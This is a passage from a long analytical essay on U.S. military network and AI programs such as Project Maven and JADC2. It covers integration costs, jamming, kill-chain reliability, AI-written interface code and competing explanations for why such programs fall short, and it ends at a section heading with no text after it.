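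CSIS calls the first day in Iran a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, a comparison that seems to rely on the same official's baseline of fewer than 100. The first day of an air campaign is a poor test of how fast software finds targets, because planners can choose many of them in advance. Manson points out that some of the Iranian targets were moving or newly discovered, and Maven would have helped most with those, but nobody has published how many there were.

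None of these numbers shows whether the targets were correctly identified. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in Iran in the spring, and Stanley's count in September did not include an error rate. The Air Force's truck counts over the Ho Chi Minh Trail had a similar weakness.

In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, former Army aviation officer Steckler (2026) accepts that AI has greatly increased the speed and scale of American airstrikes. But he argues that the increase has brought no strategic success and has not changed how the United States fights. He compares the bombing of Iran to that of Vietnam, where the number of sorties was a notoriously bad measure of progress.

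Pentagon officials see Maven very differently. Stanley called the combination of new algorithms and troops who rework their procedures around them "magic on the battlefield," and Mazol said commands want the software as soon as they see what it can do. Both sides could be right, because the officials are talking about whether Maven helps a headquarters find and strike targets, while Steckler is asking whether the strikes helped win the war.

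Steckler's evidence is weak as a criticism of the software, since a good targeting system can't make up for a bad strategy, and we don't know how the war would have gone without Maven. But it is strong evidence against grander claims, such as one speaker's at a Palantir event that cutting the kill chain from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. That did not happen with Iran. Stanley himself said that the Pentagon is "really good" at tactical uses but not at connecting its supply chains for a war lasting months or years.

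### Does Maven break the pattern?

| Part | Scope | Schedule | Cost | Use | Effect in war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video detection, from 2017 | Fielded; no published test of the promised gain per analyst | Met | Budget classified | Poor at first, then over 60 sites | Slight at first |
| Maven Smart System | Far beyond the 2017 promise | No original deadline | No public baseline; ceiling near $1.3 billion | Over 100,000 users | Helped Ukraine; faster strikes in Iran, but their value is disputed |

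These scores are better than those of any large network program since Future Combat Systems. Maven shows that the Pentagon can get integrated AI software into wide use, which refutes the strong version of the pessimists' case. It does not refute the narrower claim that programs promising integration from the outset tend to fall short, because Maven did not begin with that promise.

Maven started with 38 kinds of objects in one kind of video, while JADC2 set out to cover every service's sensors and weapons. That narrow start makes Maven closer to Blue Force Tracker, and it added new jobs only when a user wanted them. It also relied on support from above. Robert Work gave it money and protection, and CSET concluded that the corps could not have succeeded without support from the top of the Pentagon. The important difference from JADC2 is that senior officials backed a team and let it change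 its plans.

Palantir also made integration easier by showing more than 150 data feeds in one commercial product, the Maven Smart System. This mostly requires permission to copy data out of other systems, whereas JADC2 also needed the services to change the systems themselves. The drawback is dependence on Palantir, which would presumably be even harder to replace than Anthropic's models. The Pentagon has already struggled to replace those because, according to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, it had been "single-threaded on one vendor."

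War also gave Maven users who needed it immediately and could tell whether it worked, which JADC2 has mostly lacked. Work's original worry was China, yet the team had enormous difficulty getting Indo-Pacific Command, the headquarters that would fight China, to adopt the software. The command uses it now, but Manson reports that Maven's accuracy against Chinese ships is still disappointing, despite an effort since 2023 to collect images of them, and sea spray on a boat's only camera can be enough to lose a target. Maven also hasn't faced an enemy with China's ability to jam its links and attack its satellites.

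The part of Maven that most resembles a traditional integrated program has done badly. In 2017 the general overseeing the project wanted to run the algorithms on the drones themselves, so that the software would still work if communications failed. The team later tried this on several types of drones. Manson says automatic target recognition on them has not been successful, because the algorithms came late, offices fought each other, and the drone companies preferred their own software. Here Maven had to fit into many separately built machines, and it had the same trouble as other integrated programs.

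Selection also favors successes, not only memorable failures. Manson mentions some 800 other AI projects at the Pentagon, and we are discussing Maven because it took off. In late 2022, when its work was divided between two agencies and its transition was in trouble with Congress, a skeptic could have dismissed it as easily as Link 16 in 1985. That is a reason to be careful about declaring JADC2 a failure in its seventh year.

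Maven's next phase will be a better test, because the Pentagon is turning it into the kind of program that has usually disappointed. Feinberg wrote that AI-enabled decision-making should be the cornerstone of the JADC2 strategy, and the Pentagon may move Maven into the proposed JADC2 program office. The software now has to serve logistics, budgeting and every level of the Marine Corps, and Mazol says that secure computing power is one of the department's biggest challenges. Commands used to choose whether to adopt Maven, but many will soon receive it automatically. The Marine Corps could settle part of the question by publishing how many people who got accounts in October 2026 still log in a year later.

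## The technical cost of connecting many systems

Maven struggled most on drones, where it had to fit into machines from several manufacturers. Simpler equipment has the same trouble. During exercises in Europe, an American counter-drone system in Romania could not connect to an American radar, according to TechRadar, which cited the Financial Times. Both may have worked as designed. GAO found that the Pentagon mostly bought systems to do their own jobs well and gave less weight to connecting them. Army officials told MeriTalk that connecting them later took extra time and money and did not always succeed.

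### Counting the links

Each of n systems can link to n−1 others, so there are n(n−1)/2 possible links, counting each pair once. Ten systems have 45 possible links and 100 have 4,950, or 110 times as many. GAO says that full command of a contested battlefield would require linking "hundreds of critical systems." Three hundred systems would have 44,850 possible links.

Some pairs of systems don't need a link, such as a howitzer and a payroll system. But connecting every sensor to every shooter, as JADC2 originally promised, would require a large share of the possible links. Fifty kinds of sensor and fifty kinds of weapon make 2,500 links, about half of the 4,950 possible among 100 systems.

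The links also need upkeep. Suppose each of 100 fully connected systems gets two software updates a year. Each update could break any of that system's 99 links, so engineers would have to make 19,800 checks a year, even if the military added no new systems.

The usual remedy is a common standard. If every system can translate its messages into one shared format, 100 systems need only 100 adapters, and updating each system twice a year means 200 checks. The hard part is then agreeing on the format and keeping it current. Fortunato (2016), in *STITCHES*, a set of slides on DARPA-funded research, argues that a global standard takes enormous effort to agree on, suits no particular user very well, and is very hard to change afterward. The Pentagon writes requirements for weapons that must last 30 years or more, so the standard will almost certainly need to change. Link 16's fixed catalog of messages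 avoided much of this difficulty, but it is a poor fit for data that nobody anticipated when the catalog was written.

Standards have also evolved until systems built to them could no longer work together, as Garza and Quadri (2024) point out in *Bridging the Interoperability Gap Using Large Language Models and STITCHES*. Two radios may comply with the same standard and still fail to connect because one uses the 2015 version and the other uses the 2022 version.

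In STITCHES, the DARPA tool that Fortunato describes, engineers record each system's messages in a shared database, along with translations between some of them. If one translation leads from A to B and another from B to C, the software chains them and writes the code to get from A to C. In principle 100 systems need only about 100 translations, rather than one for every pair, and no common format. But according to Fortunato's slides, people on both sides still have to work out each translation together. A chain can also lose information. For example, if B has no field for altitude, C won't receive altitude from A.

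*Integrated by Mission—Federated for Execution*, a paper by the Hudson Institute, a think tank, and a defense industry association's research arm, favors this sort of piecemeal connection. Seraphin and the Hudson co-authors warn that setting standards from the top could take decades to produce a single kill chain. That seems too pessimistic given Link 16, slow as it was.

### The same message with two meanings

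Some mismatches are easy to fix. In an example from DARPA (2016), one system calls a position "Spot" and another calls it "Place," and they use different coordinates. Software can convert both the names and the coordinates.

In a subtler case from Fortunato's slides, a sensor and a tracking system both have a field called "Time," but the tracker's value is always 17 lower. Fortunato gives no unit, but the number probably comes from the gap between GPS time and civil time, which was 17 seconds in 2016. A jet flying at 250 meters a second covers more than four kilometers in that time, so unless someone corrects for the difference, the tracker will put the jet in the wrong place even if every message arrives intact. A leap second at the end of 2016 increased the gap to 18 seconds, so a translation with 17 written into it would now be off by a second.

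Differences in definition are harder to spot. Suppose a radar sends a missile battery a message that reads "hostile track." In the radar's software, a "track" is anything detected on two sweeps in a row, and "hostile" means that the object failed to answer the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. In the battery's software, a "track" is an object that two sensors have confirmed, and "hostile" means that an officer has identified it as an enemy and the crew may fire. A friendly helicopter with a broken transponder would therefore appear on the battery's screen as an enemy that the crew may fire on.

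These two systems can exchange data, but they are not interoperable, because the battery can't use the data correctly. An engineer who knew both definitions could translate the radar's "hostile" as "unknown." But someone first has to discover that the definitions differ, and the message doesn't show this. If the radar doesn't record why it labeled something hostile, no translation can recover the reason.

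### Secrecy

A common data format doesn't help two systems exchange data if their networks aren't allowed to connect. Officials told GAO that moving data between classification levels causes some of the largest delays in JADC2. Restrictive labels can be difficult to remove, even when sharing the data would serve American interests. The intelligence agencies have their own data standards and often don't share their data with the rest of the Pentagon.

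Connecting systems is slow even for small jobs. In April 2026 the Army opened a data center in Maryland where 25 soldiers and engineers connect systems on request. Defense One's *Army’s data-merging cell needs a few years to untangle the mess* (2026) reports that they had handled 68 requests by late May. Some took a few hours, but the average was two to three weeks, mostly because the team had to wait for managers to approve sending the data through new channels. That is still an improvement. An officer in the 25th Infantry Division said a similar link, which put Air Force weather data on soldiers' screens, had taken three months the year before.

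### Bandwidth and jamming

Translating messages takes very little computing time. In tests on an ordinary workstation, code that STITCHES generated could change every field in a stream of radar messages at roughly 700 to 1,000 megabits per second, with a delay of about two milliseconds or less. Fortunato ran those tests with no network between the programs, whereas in the field the radio link is usually the slowest part.

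A compressed high-definition video stream needs around 4 megabits per second, while a position report might need 1,000 bits. A 1-megabit link can therefore carry a thousand position reports every second but not the video stream. This is roughly why Blue Force Tracker kept working in Iraq when imagery could not get through. Relaying makes the problem worse because radios on one channel take turns, and each relay uses the channel again to pass a message on. Engineers can reduce the load by analyzing video on the drone and sending only the coordinates of what it shows.

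Jamming reduces the capacity of the link. A jammer adds noise at the receiver, and the most data a radio channel can carry is

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N),

where B is the width of the channel in hertz, S is the strength of the signal and N is the strength of the noise. Take a 10-megahertz channel with a signal 15 times stronger than the noise. It can carry at most 40 megabits per second, or about ten video streams. If a jammer raises the noise 15-fold, the maximum falls to 10 megabits. If it raises the noise 150-fold, the maximum is about 1.4 megabits, which is too little for a single video but still enough for 1,400 position reports a second. So jamming tends to cut off imagery first, and imagery is what targeting software most needs.

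A jammer is usually closer to the receiver than the transmitter is. In open air, the strength of a signal falls with the square of the distance, so a jammer ten kilometers from the receiver delivers 100 times the power of an equally powerful transmitter 100 kilometers away. Radios can resist by hopping between frequencies, as Link 16 does, or by aiming a narrow beam, but hopping uses up some of the link's capacity and narrow beams need more expensive antennas. Troops also avoid transmitting because the enemy can locate the source and shell it.

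Jamming harms a network by more than the loss of one link. If everything runs through one hub, jamming the hub disconnects everybody. A mesh, in which each radio relays for the others, can route around a jammed area, but the surviving links then have to carry the diverted traffic as well as their own. A jammer can also send false GPS signals (spoofing), and a well-connected network will spread the false positions quickly.

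Some units avoid radio altogether. Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026) describes a small attack drone that its pilot can control through a fiber-optic cable, so jamming can't break the link. This works for one pilot and one drone, but is impractical for linking a fighter to a destroyer. Drones can also guide themselves when the link fails, so they no longer need it.

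The Army does not always practice operating without network connections. At a hackathon in Colorado in May 2026, soldiers ordered spare parts by tablet through live links to the Army's logistics systems. *Connecting Soldiers to Army Business Systems* (Dietz, 2026) quotes the project director responsible for those systems as wanting future exercises to cover "disconnected operations."

### Six steps in a row

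Several good systems can be unreliable when they are combined. Suppose each of the six steps in the kill chain works 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. The whole chain then works 0.9⁶ of the time, or 53 percent. If each step works 99 percent of the time, the whole chain works 94 percent of the time.

This calculation assumes that failures are independent, meaning that one step's failure makes another's no more or less likely, but they usually aren't. If each of the six steps works 90 percent of the time but they all fail together, because they depend on the same satellite, the chain works 90 percent of the time. If no two steps ever fail on the same occasion, it works only 40 percent of the time. The 53 percent is therefore an illustration, not an estimate for any real force.

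Each step is less reliable on days when there is jamming. If every step in a six-step chain works 99 percent of the time in peace but 70 percent under jamming, the reliability of the whole chain falls from 94 percent to 12 percent. A program could therefore report excellent average reliability over a year of exercises and still fail in battle.

People and backups improve these odds. Staff who lose a target can find it again. If each 90 percent step has a separate, equally reliable backup, the step and its backup both fail only 1 percent of the time, and the chain's chance of success rises from 53 to 94 percent. This is the best argument for CSIS's "kill web." But the backups have to be separate, and two radios that use the same satellite both fail if the satellite does.

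### What AI adds

Artificial intelligence adds steps to the chain, and the reliability of those steps is hard to know in advance. Connecting a feed gives a model more data, but the model can't learn to recognize a new kind of launcher until somebody has labeled examples of it.

Recognition models also perform worse in new terrain, as Maven's did in the Philippines. If five steps each work 99 percent of the time and the recognition step works 30 percent of the time, the whole chain works about 29 percent of the time, and improving the other five steps can't raise that above 30 percent.

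When ordinary software is updated, engineers can often see which part changed and retest that part. Retraining a neural network can change its behavior everywhere at once, so tests of the old version become weak evidence about the new one. Systems that use the network's output may also go wrong. Suppose a targeting display shows only detections that the model scores above 0.8 for confidence. If the new version scores the same trucks below 0.8, they disappear from the display, although nobody changed the display or its link to the model.

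The Pentagon has begun to deal with this. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that, under rules that took effect on September 8, 2026, the department's components must check an AI tool's performance before deployment and keep monitoring it in use. Software teams must also record which models, versions and important datasets they used to write or test their code. Monitoring should catch some failures, but only after the new version is in use.

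### Can language models write the connections?

The strongest reason to doubt this account is that AI can now write the code that translates between systems. If each link costs a few dollars, the 4,950 links needed to connect every pair of 100 systems are no longer a serious obstacle.

The idea of generating software to connect incompatible systems is older than language models. In 2020 Breaking Defense reported that STITCHES was producing such software in about 45 minutes. DARPA (2020) reported that STITCHES carried messages between systems that year in a live exercise, in which software picked a plan and alerted fighters to intercept cruise missiles. An Air Force electronic warfare wing later adopted it, AFCEA reported. But STITCHES did not end the Pentagon's integration problem. Its programming language was hard to learn, and with funding about to run out, the program's sponsor told FedScoop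 that the team that built its database would disband.

Language models could remove the need to learn the language. Garza and Quadri tried this in 2024 with Phi-3, a small model that could run on a classified network, and 324 pieces of existing translation code. The model called a function that did not exist and, in one test, multiplied the wrong variable by pi. Current models are far better, so we can infer little from those errors about how models would perform in 2026.

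In *The Make-or-Buy Line has Moved*, Green (2026), who took part in an Army trial of AI agents, describes writing 9,500 lines of code over two weekends, with less than 20 hours of attention and about $1,700 in model fees. A standard government formula estimated that the same work would take 6,000 to 7,000 engineering hours. Even a tenth of that estimate would be more than 30 times the hours Green spent. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that software staff embedded at U.S. Transportation Command also prototyped dozens of apps during the war with Iran.

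Green's project was a tool for searching laws and regulations, which are public, so no contractor had to reveal an interface and nobody had to move data between classification levels. A mistake could mislead a contracting officer but would not cause a helicopter to be shot down.

#### Operation Jailbreak

The best 2026 evidence on weapons comes from Operation Jailbreak, a series of Army hackathons that began in May at Fort Carson, Colorado. The U.S. Army's *Army advances historic, first 'Right to Integrate' hackathon* (2026) reports that about 600 people from more than 50 companies opened the interfaces of more than 70 military systems during the three-week first event. In about two days, six companies combined a radar, a machine gun, a ground robot and software from several of the companies into two drone-killing vehicles, according to DefenseScoop's *Two days, one drone killer* (2026).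 *CSC2 'Breaks Out' at Historic Army Hackathon, Operation Jailbreak* (Danfelt, 2026) describes how engineers also connected Anduril's air defense network to software that warns of chemical and biological hazards.

Engineers took days to build these links, which had been missing for years. The Army's account does not mention AI-written code, although many of the engineers presumably used it. The change was that companies had to show their interfaces to the Army and to their competitors to take part. DefenseScoop's *Operation Jailbreak* (2026) quotes Army Secretary Dan Driscoll as blaming a "first-mover problem," in which no company would open its interfaces until it knew that the others would. The companies sent their engineers at no cost to the Army, so the speed of the event doesn't show what the work cost.

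The Army sent a few of the patches to troops in the Middle East almost immediately, but the troops had not yet used them in action when *Software patches from Army hackathon going straight to troops in CENTCOM* (Defense One, 2026) appeared in May. At that point, the Army still planned to test and harden the rest in laboratories in Alabama and Maryland. When the hackathon series ended in late August, the Army said systems from different vendors could now exchange data "seamlessly" (quoted in Ceder, 2026, *US Army hackathon sets backdrop for an AUSA focused on autonomy*). It has shown that the links can work, but it has not published results from jammed conditions or from after the vendors' next round of updates.

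#### What code can and can't remove

| Cost | What AI-written code can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Writing adapters | Remove most of it | Access to both interfaces |
| Units, formats and coordinates | Remove nearly all of it | Finding undocumented differences |
| Definitions such as "hostile" | Compare documents and suggest a match | Agreement between the people responsible |
| Software updates | Rewrite and retest links quickly | Trials with real equipment |
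| Secrecy | Speed up some checks | Permission from the owner of the data |
| Bandwidth | Compress data or send less of it | The limit of the radio channel |
| Jamming | Reroute and change frequency faster | Lost capacity |

Faster coding saves little time when most of a job is waiting for permission. Suppose the Army's data center takes three weeks, or 15 working days, to build a link, and 12 of those days go to waiting for approval. Even if writing the code took no time, the job would still take 12 days. Brigadier General Michael Kaloostian, who oversees the center, thinks AI may eventually grant permissions too, but not in the next two to three years. That estimate could be too cautious given how fast AI is improving, but the owners of the data would still have to agree to let an AI decide.

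Review is another limit. The September rules require developers to treat AI-generated code as "unverified input" and review it before use, and they require a human to approve AI-generated changes that affect security or safety. At 300 lines an hour, one person would need about 32 hours to read Green's 9,500 lines, longer than Green spent on the whole project. AI may also reduce review time, at least for security checks. In October the Army launched Project Gatekeeper to speed up its approval of vendors' software, and it plans to add frontier AI models to the testing (Mitchell, 2026, *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*).

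Cheaper software development also makes it easier to create more systems. At Fort Carson, the logistics project director noticed that some of the new apps might overlap, and the Army's chief information officer is working on a process to stop vendors from building duplicates. If units add 50 applications to 100 existing systems, the number of possible links between pairs rises from 4,950 to 11,175.

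## Competing explanations for the shortfalls

Every integrated program is technically hard, but that doesn't explain why the Pentagon eventually got Link 16 into aircraft and ships across several services but never got the Joint Tactical Radio System's vehicle radio past its trials. Some critics blame the services' control of their own budgets, and others blame central planning. Still others say the Pentagon's culture rewards big promises over candor. Several scholars argue that no network could deliver the complete picture of the battlefield that these programs promise.

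Which explanation is right matters because the remedies conflict. If budgets are the problem, the Pentagon needs a stronger central office. Critics of central planning think such an office would repeat the original mistake with more money.

### Who controls the money

A data link that lets Air Force planes pass targets to Army missile batteries costs the Air Force money and mostly helps the Army, so Air Force officials have good reason to give it low priority when money is short. GAO regards this as typical behavior by the services. Someone above both services therefore has to insist on the link, but Todd Harrison, the budget analyst who wrote a 2021 CSIS brief on battle networks, thinks the Pentagon had already tried giving that job to officials who couldn't do it.

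Harrison had in mind the office that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld put in charge of networks in 2003, which did not control the services' budgets and which the Pentagon later abolished. He warned that if the Pentagon also left JADC2 to the services, each would probably build new command systems that worked well in its own domain, while links between services would come second or get no money. In 2025 GAO found much the same. Harrison's forecast, made four years earlier, is better evidence than an explanation made in hindsight, although the outcome was fairly easy to predict.

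Harrison doubted that a powerful central office would easily fix the problem. A joint program office would give Congress one person to hold accountable, but it might also create a program "too big to fail and too big to succeed." An independent agency with its own budget, like the Missile Defense Agency, could build systems that the services then declined to use. A combatant command with the power to buy equipment would know what its troops needed now, but might neglect needs more than a few years away.

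Giving a program one integrator and one budget is not enough to make it succeed, though it may be necessary. Future Combat Systems had both and failed, while JADC2 had neither and stalled. Defenders of the budget explanation can correctly point out that the Army's authority over Future Combat Systems was incomplete, because the program depended on radios that other offices managed. But nearly every integrated program will need something that another office controls. More authority also would not have made a 20-ton vehicle as well protected as a tank.

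The F-35 fighter is a useful further test because one joint office has managed it for the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps since 2001. Steckler points out that the program still had more than a decade of delays and $250 billion in cost growth. The comparison is imperfect, since building one plane differs from connecting hundreds of systems. But the office did achieve something JADC2 has not, because all three services now fly versions of the same aircraft. Its authority also covered only the F-35 program, and the plane has needed workarounds to exchange data with the F-22, which a different office managed.

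A central budget may not be necessary, at least for software, since Maven spread widely before the Pentagon ordered that it become a program of record. But Maven had powerful sponsors and didn't require the services to rebuild their own systems.

Nobody inside the Pentagon fully controls its spending. For more than a decade the Air Force has tried to retire the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, and spend the money on one better suited to heavy jamming. The House and Senate appropriations committees have repeatedly blocked the plan. A JADC2 office with its own budget would have to satisfy the same committees, and it still couldn't make Australia and Japan share data with each other.

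### The case against a central plan

Clark and Patt, analysts at the Hudson Institute, argued in a 2022 op-ed that JADC2 was failing because the Pentagon was running it from the top. They thought synchronizing the military's hundreds of networks was too big a job. They also argued that universal standards had suited the simple landline telephone system but would not suit a war, in which troops have to keep adapting. Units from different services usually don't work together until they reach the region where they may have to fight, so planners in Washington have to guess which connections will matter.

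Clark and Patt would start with a problem a particular commander faces, such as stopping an invasion fleet, and connect only the forces already in the region or on their way. They pointed to Ukraine, whose troops had joined drones, anti-tank missiles, cell phones and satellite internet terminals into working networks without waiting for a plan from the defense ministry.

Three Air Force officers, Birch, Reeves and DeWees (2020), gave a political explanation in *Building the Command and Control of the Future from the Bottom Up*. They argued that the services cooperate less the further they are from the battlefield, because they compete for a fixed budget in Washington, while troops in combat need each other to survive. The officers had a stake in the argument, since they thought their own specialty, controlling air strikes for Army units, was well suited to the new work. They would have kept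 central direction but wanted more of the effort to begin on the battlefield, and they compared the task to the transcontinental railroad, which crews built from both ends.

In 2023, Sharp and Hacker thought the central controls that the Pentagon had already added were appropriate, but they warned against putting all of JADC2 under one program office, an option Harrison had thought worth considering. They cited Thomas McNaugher's study of weapons buying, which found that managers who are unwilling to waste money on early mistakes will probably waste much more later. They also argued that if senior officials pick winners before the experiments have produced results, the losers may turn against the whole effort.

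The Joint Tactical Radio System is good evidence for this explanation. In 2003 the Pentagon required all its new radios to follow the program's software standard, according to CSIS. But engineers had not written the compliance guidelines for radios that used much higher frequencies and data rates, such as some satellite terminals, so program managers had to meet a rule that didn't fit their equipment. The XVIII Airborne Corps, which kept revising its goals, made much better progress.

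Link 16 and SAGE are harder for critics of central planning to explain. Link 16 works because a central authority fixed the catalog of messages, and the Air Force designed SAGE centrally and used it for more than two decades. Clark and Patt could answer that tracking aircraft is more like running the telephone system than fighting a ground war, because the messages stay much the same from year to year. I think that answer is right, but it leaves only the narrower claim that central standards do badly when nobody yet knows what the users will need to say to each other.

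A later article by Clark and Patt, *Joint Integration Emerging as the Solution for CJADC2*, narrows the disagreement between the two camps. They reported that JADC2 had begun to make progress after the Pentagon stopped emphasizing universal standards, but they now called funding the most significant roadblock. Twenty years earlier, combining systems had mostly meant training the operators. Now it required software interfaces that the budgets of the offices buying ships and aircraft didn't cover, and no one was responsible for paying for the joint ones. Clark and Patt welcomed a Senate proposal to move some integration funding to the Pentagon's AI office. They therefore accept that a central office should hold money for integration, but they disagree with the planners about who should choose which systems to connect.

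### Promises and candor

Neither budgets nor central standards can explain why the Army's decade-long attempt to pair Apache helicopters with Shadow drones fell short. The Army owned both aircraft, and the manufacturer had designed the Shadow so that an Apache pilot could take control of it. Steckler, who served in one of the squadrons, uses the case to show how a program can continue after its users have given up on it.

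Teaming Apaches with drones had worked in Iraq in 2006. A retired colonel who commanded the aviation brigade there told Steckler that it raised mission success from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. The task force in Iraq used several kinds of drone and kept changing its equipment and methods. In 2014 the Army began putting Apaches and Shadow drones under one command, partly to make up for a scout helicopter it was retiring. But the Shadow was aging, took a long time to launch and could not fly in some weather that an Apache could. Its controls were also poorly integrated into the cockpit, which gave busy pilots one more thing to troubleshoot.

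Some units left their Shadows at home when they went to war, but the Army kept the pairing until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. It was still publishing papers praising the pairing after announcing that it would end. In 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing. Steckler blames a culture that promotes people who persevere and report success, and junior leaders' lack of a good way to report problems. This is one former officer's account, but it is more credible because his own unit benefited from the behavior he criticizes.

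Larger programs show similar signs, as when officers treated wargames as proof that Future Combat Systems would work. Congress adds to the pressure. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, recalls asking House appropriators for money to experiment. They wanted every line of the request accounted for, and he left feeling as if he had been "punched in the face for 30 minutes." The committee was right to ask where the money would go, but the question gives officials who can't yet know the answer an incentive to invent a confident one.

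The same culture also produced Maven, and incentives that were equally bad everywhere couldn't explain why one program did better than another. Steckler's argument works only if incentives vary locally, and some evidence suggests they do. Maven's leaders promised little in public, and the XVIII Airborne Corps let soldiers switch off algorithms that didn't help. But it is easy to infer bad incentives from a program's failure. A fairer test would record, before the outcome is known, whether a program had set measurable goals, published its failures and allowed its users to refuse the product.

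### War and the complete picture

Jon Lindsay, a political scientist who served as an officer with a special operations task force in Iraq, thinks the programs' goal is mistaken. His book *Information Technology and Military Power* argues that technology meant to reduce uncertainty in war also creates new uncertainty, because people have to connect, repair and interpret it. He calls this problem information friction.

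Lindsay's response to reviewers in Grauer, Biddle and colleagues (2021), *Roundtable XII-9*, attributes friction to mismatches between military problems and their solutions. Institutionalized solutions, which rely on standard procedures, suit constrained problems, which are structured and slow to change. "Organic" solutions, which people improvise, suit unconstrained problems. When an enemy changes tactics, a standardized system can give headquarters a tidy but outdated picture. When troops keep improvising after a problem has settled down, they can end up with many tools that don't fit together.

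Enemies help create these mismatches because a standardized system that works gives them a reason to change their behavior. For example, the North Vietnamese changed theirs to fool Igloo White's sensors. If Lindsay is right, central planning and improvisation are each the right method only for a time, and a good organization has to notice when to switch.

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, extended the argument to AI. They divided a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction here means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in an image is a truck. Judgment means deciding what outcomes are worth, such as how much risk to civilians a strike on the truck would justify. AI makes prediction cheaper, and just as cheap bread increases the demand for butter, cheap predictions increase the demand for judgment. Good data and clear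 goals decide where automation works:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goal** | Machines do well: logistics, administration | Automation is risky: targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines together: intelligence, planning | People do better: strategy, command |

The record fits this table fairly well. Central Command's supply-planning tool was one of the clear successes of the JADC2 experiments, and Maven's accuracy collapsed when the system moved to places for which it had little data. Enemies can also create sparse data on purpose. Steckler notes that China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt an opponent's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms.

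Two later papers by Lindsay explain why business is a poor guide to military AI. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that commercial AI benefits from stable institutions that war may not provide. In *The More Dismal Science* (2024), Lindsay gives currencies, contracts and courts as examples of such institutions, and expects AI to make coordination between forces harder in battle.

Part of Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument is becoming dated. In 2020 they could describe nearly every impressive AI achievement as a success at prediction. Today's language models also compare plans and follow loosely worded instructions, so commanders can delegate more of what used to require a person. But better models don't settle what a government should be willing to kill for, so that part of the argument still seems sound.

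Stephen Biddle, who studies military effectiveness, reviewed the book and found Lindsay's account of headquarters in Iraq very convincing. But he couldn't tell whether the case studies were meant to test the theory or only illustrate it, and he wanted a clearer link between handling information well and winning. Lindsay accepted much of this. He added that an army can win despite serious information problems if its enemy has worse ones, which is roughly what happened in Iraq in 2003.

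The theory best explains why programs have less effect in war than expected. It fits Future Combat Systems, whose designers expected information to replace armor. It explains much less about delays and overruns, since the Army's vehicle radio broke down in a field exercise, where its users faced no real enemy.

### Britain, Germany and China

If the trouble came mainly from Congress and rivalry between the American services, other countries should do better. Two theories that Steckler summarizes give reasons to doubt that they will. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argues that how fast a military adopts a technology depends on money and on the changes it must make to its organization. Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, argues that states gain a lasting advantage by spreading a technology widely, and that inventing it first is not enough.

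These theories weaken the budget explanation, because an office with plenty of money can buy software without changing how units train or who makes decisions. Organizational change can be slow even when no technology is involved. Steckler gives the example of the Army taking twelve years to replace its physical fitness test.

Britain's Morpheus program was meant to replace Bowman, the British Army's radio and data network, with a more open system that different companies could add to. In 2017 the Ministry of Defence gave General Dynamics, which had also built Bowman, a contract worth about £330 million for an early stage of the work. The contract ended in December 2023 without producing a replacement, and the army had to plan to keep Bowman into the 2030s. As with Future Combat Systems, having one main customer and one lead company was not enough to make the program succeed.

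Germany has one agency that buys equipment for all its armed forces, so it should have less trouble with rival buyers. In December 2022 it ordered about 20,000 digital radios from Rohde & Schwarz. The following year the defense ministry faced criticism because officials had not properly planned how to install them in the army's vehicles. The money and the radios were available, but officials had treated installation as secondary.

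An earlier German army did much better with a smaller task. Sharp and Hacker say its cheap radios contributed to its successful tank operations in 1939 and 1940.

China is the most interesting case because the Communist Party controls the military and no independent legislature can block its budget. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), a study for Georgetown's CSET, reviewed 59 Chinese-language journal articles by defense experts. The experts shared many of American auditors' concerns, including poor data, vulnerable networks and inadequate testing. The articles can't show that any Chinese program underdelivered, because they record what experts feared, and some of the writers may have wanted funding to fix the problems they described.

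Goldfarb and Lindsay also question whether China's military has the technical skill, flexibility and combat experience to use its AI well. Lindsay is fairly optimistic about the United States for this reason, arguing in his book that it is better prepared than some rivals to cope with complicated systems in wartime.

Three countries are a small sample, and Britain and Germany were included because their troubles became public. Still, their experience makes it unlikely that American politics is the whole explanation. The shortfalls seem to come more from a general difficulty with fitting new networks into old equipment and habits, which American politics makes worse in the United States.

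### What should happen if the cause goes away

Each explanation implies that a particular reform should produce particular results. The reforms would improve different measures of performance, so a program could do better on one measure and still fall short on another.

| Reform | Expected result if the explanation is right | What would probably remain |
|---|---|---|
| One office controls the money for joint connections | The services build links to each other, with fewer duplicate projects | Delays and overruns, as with the F-35; secrecy rules |
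| Commanders choose which systems to connect | Useful links in one region within months | Tools that don't work in other regions |
| The Pentagon protects and rewards candor | Smaller promises and earlier cancellations | The technical work of connecting systems |
| Officials give up on a complete shared picture | Narrower programs and more training without networks | Enemies who adapt |

Rewarding candor would be the easiest reform to misjudge. If it worked, reported failures would rise at first because people would stop hiding them, and Congress might conclude that the programs were getting worse. A stronger budget office could make the programs look better by producing one clean list of projects, without any improvement in the field.

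Some unevenness would remain after any of these reforms because the services have different numbers of platforms to upgrade. Sharp and Hacker calculated that the Air Force would have to upgrade about 940 aircraft to equip all its active combat fighters, while the Army would have to upgrade more than 1,200 vehicles to equip just one of its eleven armored brigades.

The Pentagon also rarely changes one thing at a time, and it is changing Maven's budget, management and users all at once. If Maven then stalls, critics of central planning will blame the new management, and others will say that the software had reached the limits of the information available to it. The best way to distinguish between these explanations would be to compare commands that can still choose their own tools with commands that can't.

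## What the record predicts for the next programs

Without settling which explanation is right, forecasters can ask how often similar programs have fallen short. Reference-class forecasting does this. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) traces the method to research by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, helped put it into practice for British transport schemes.

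### Forecasting from similar projects

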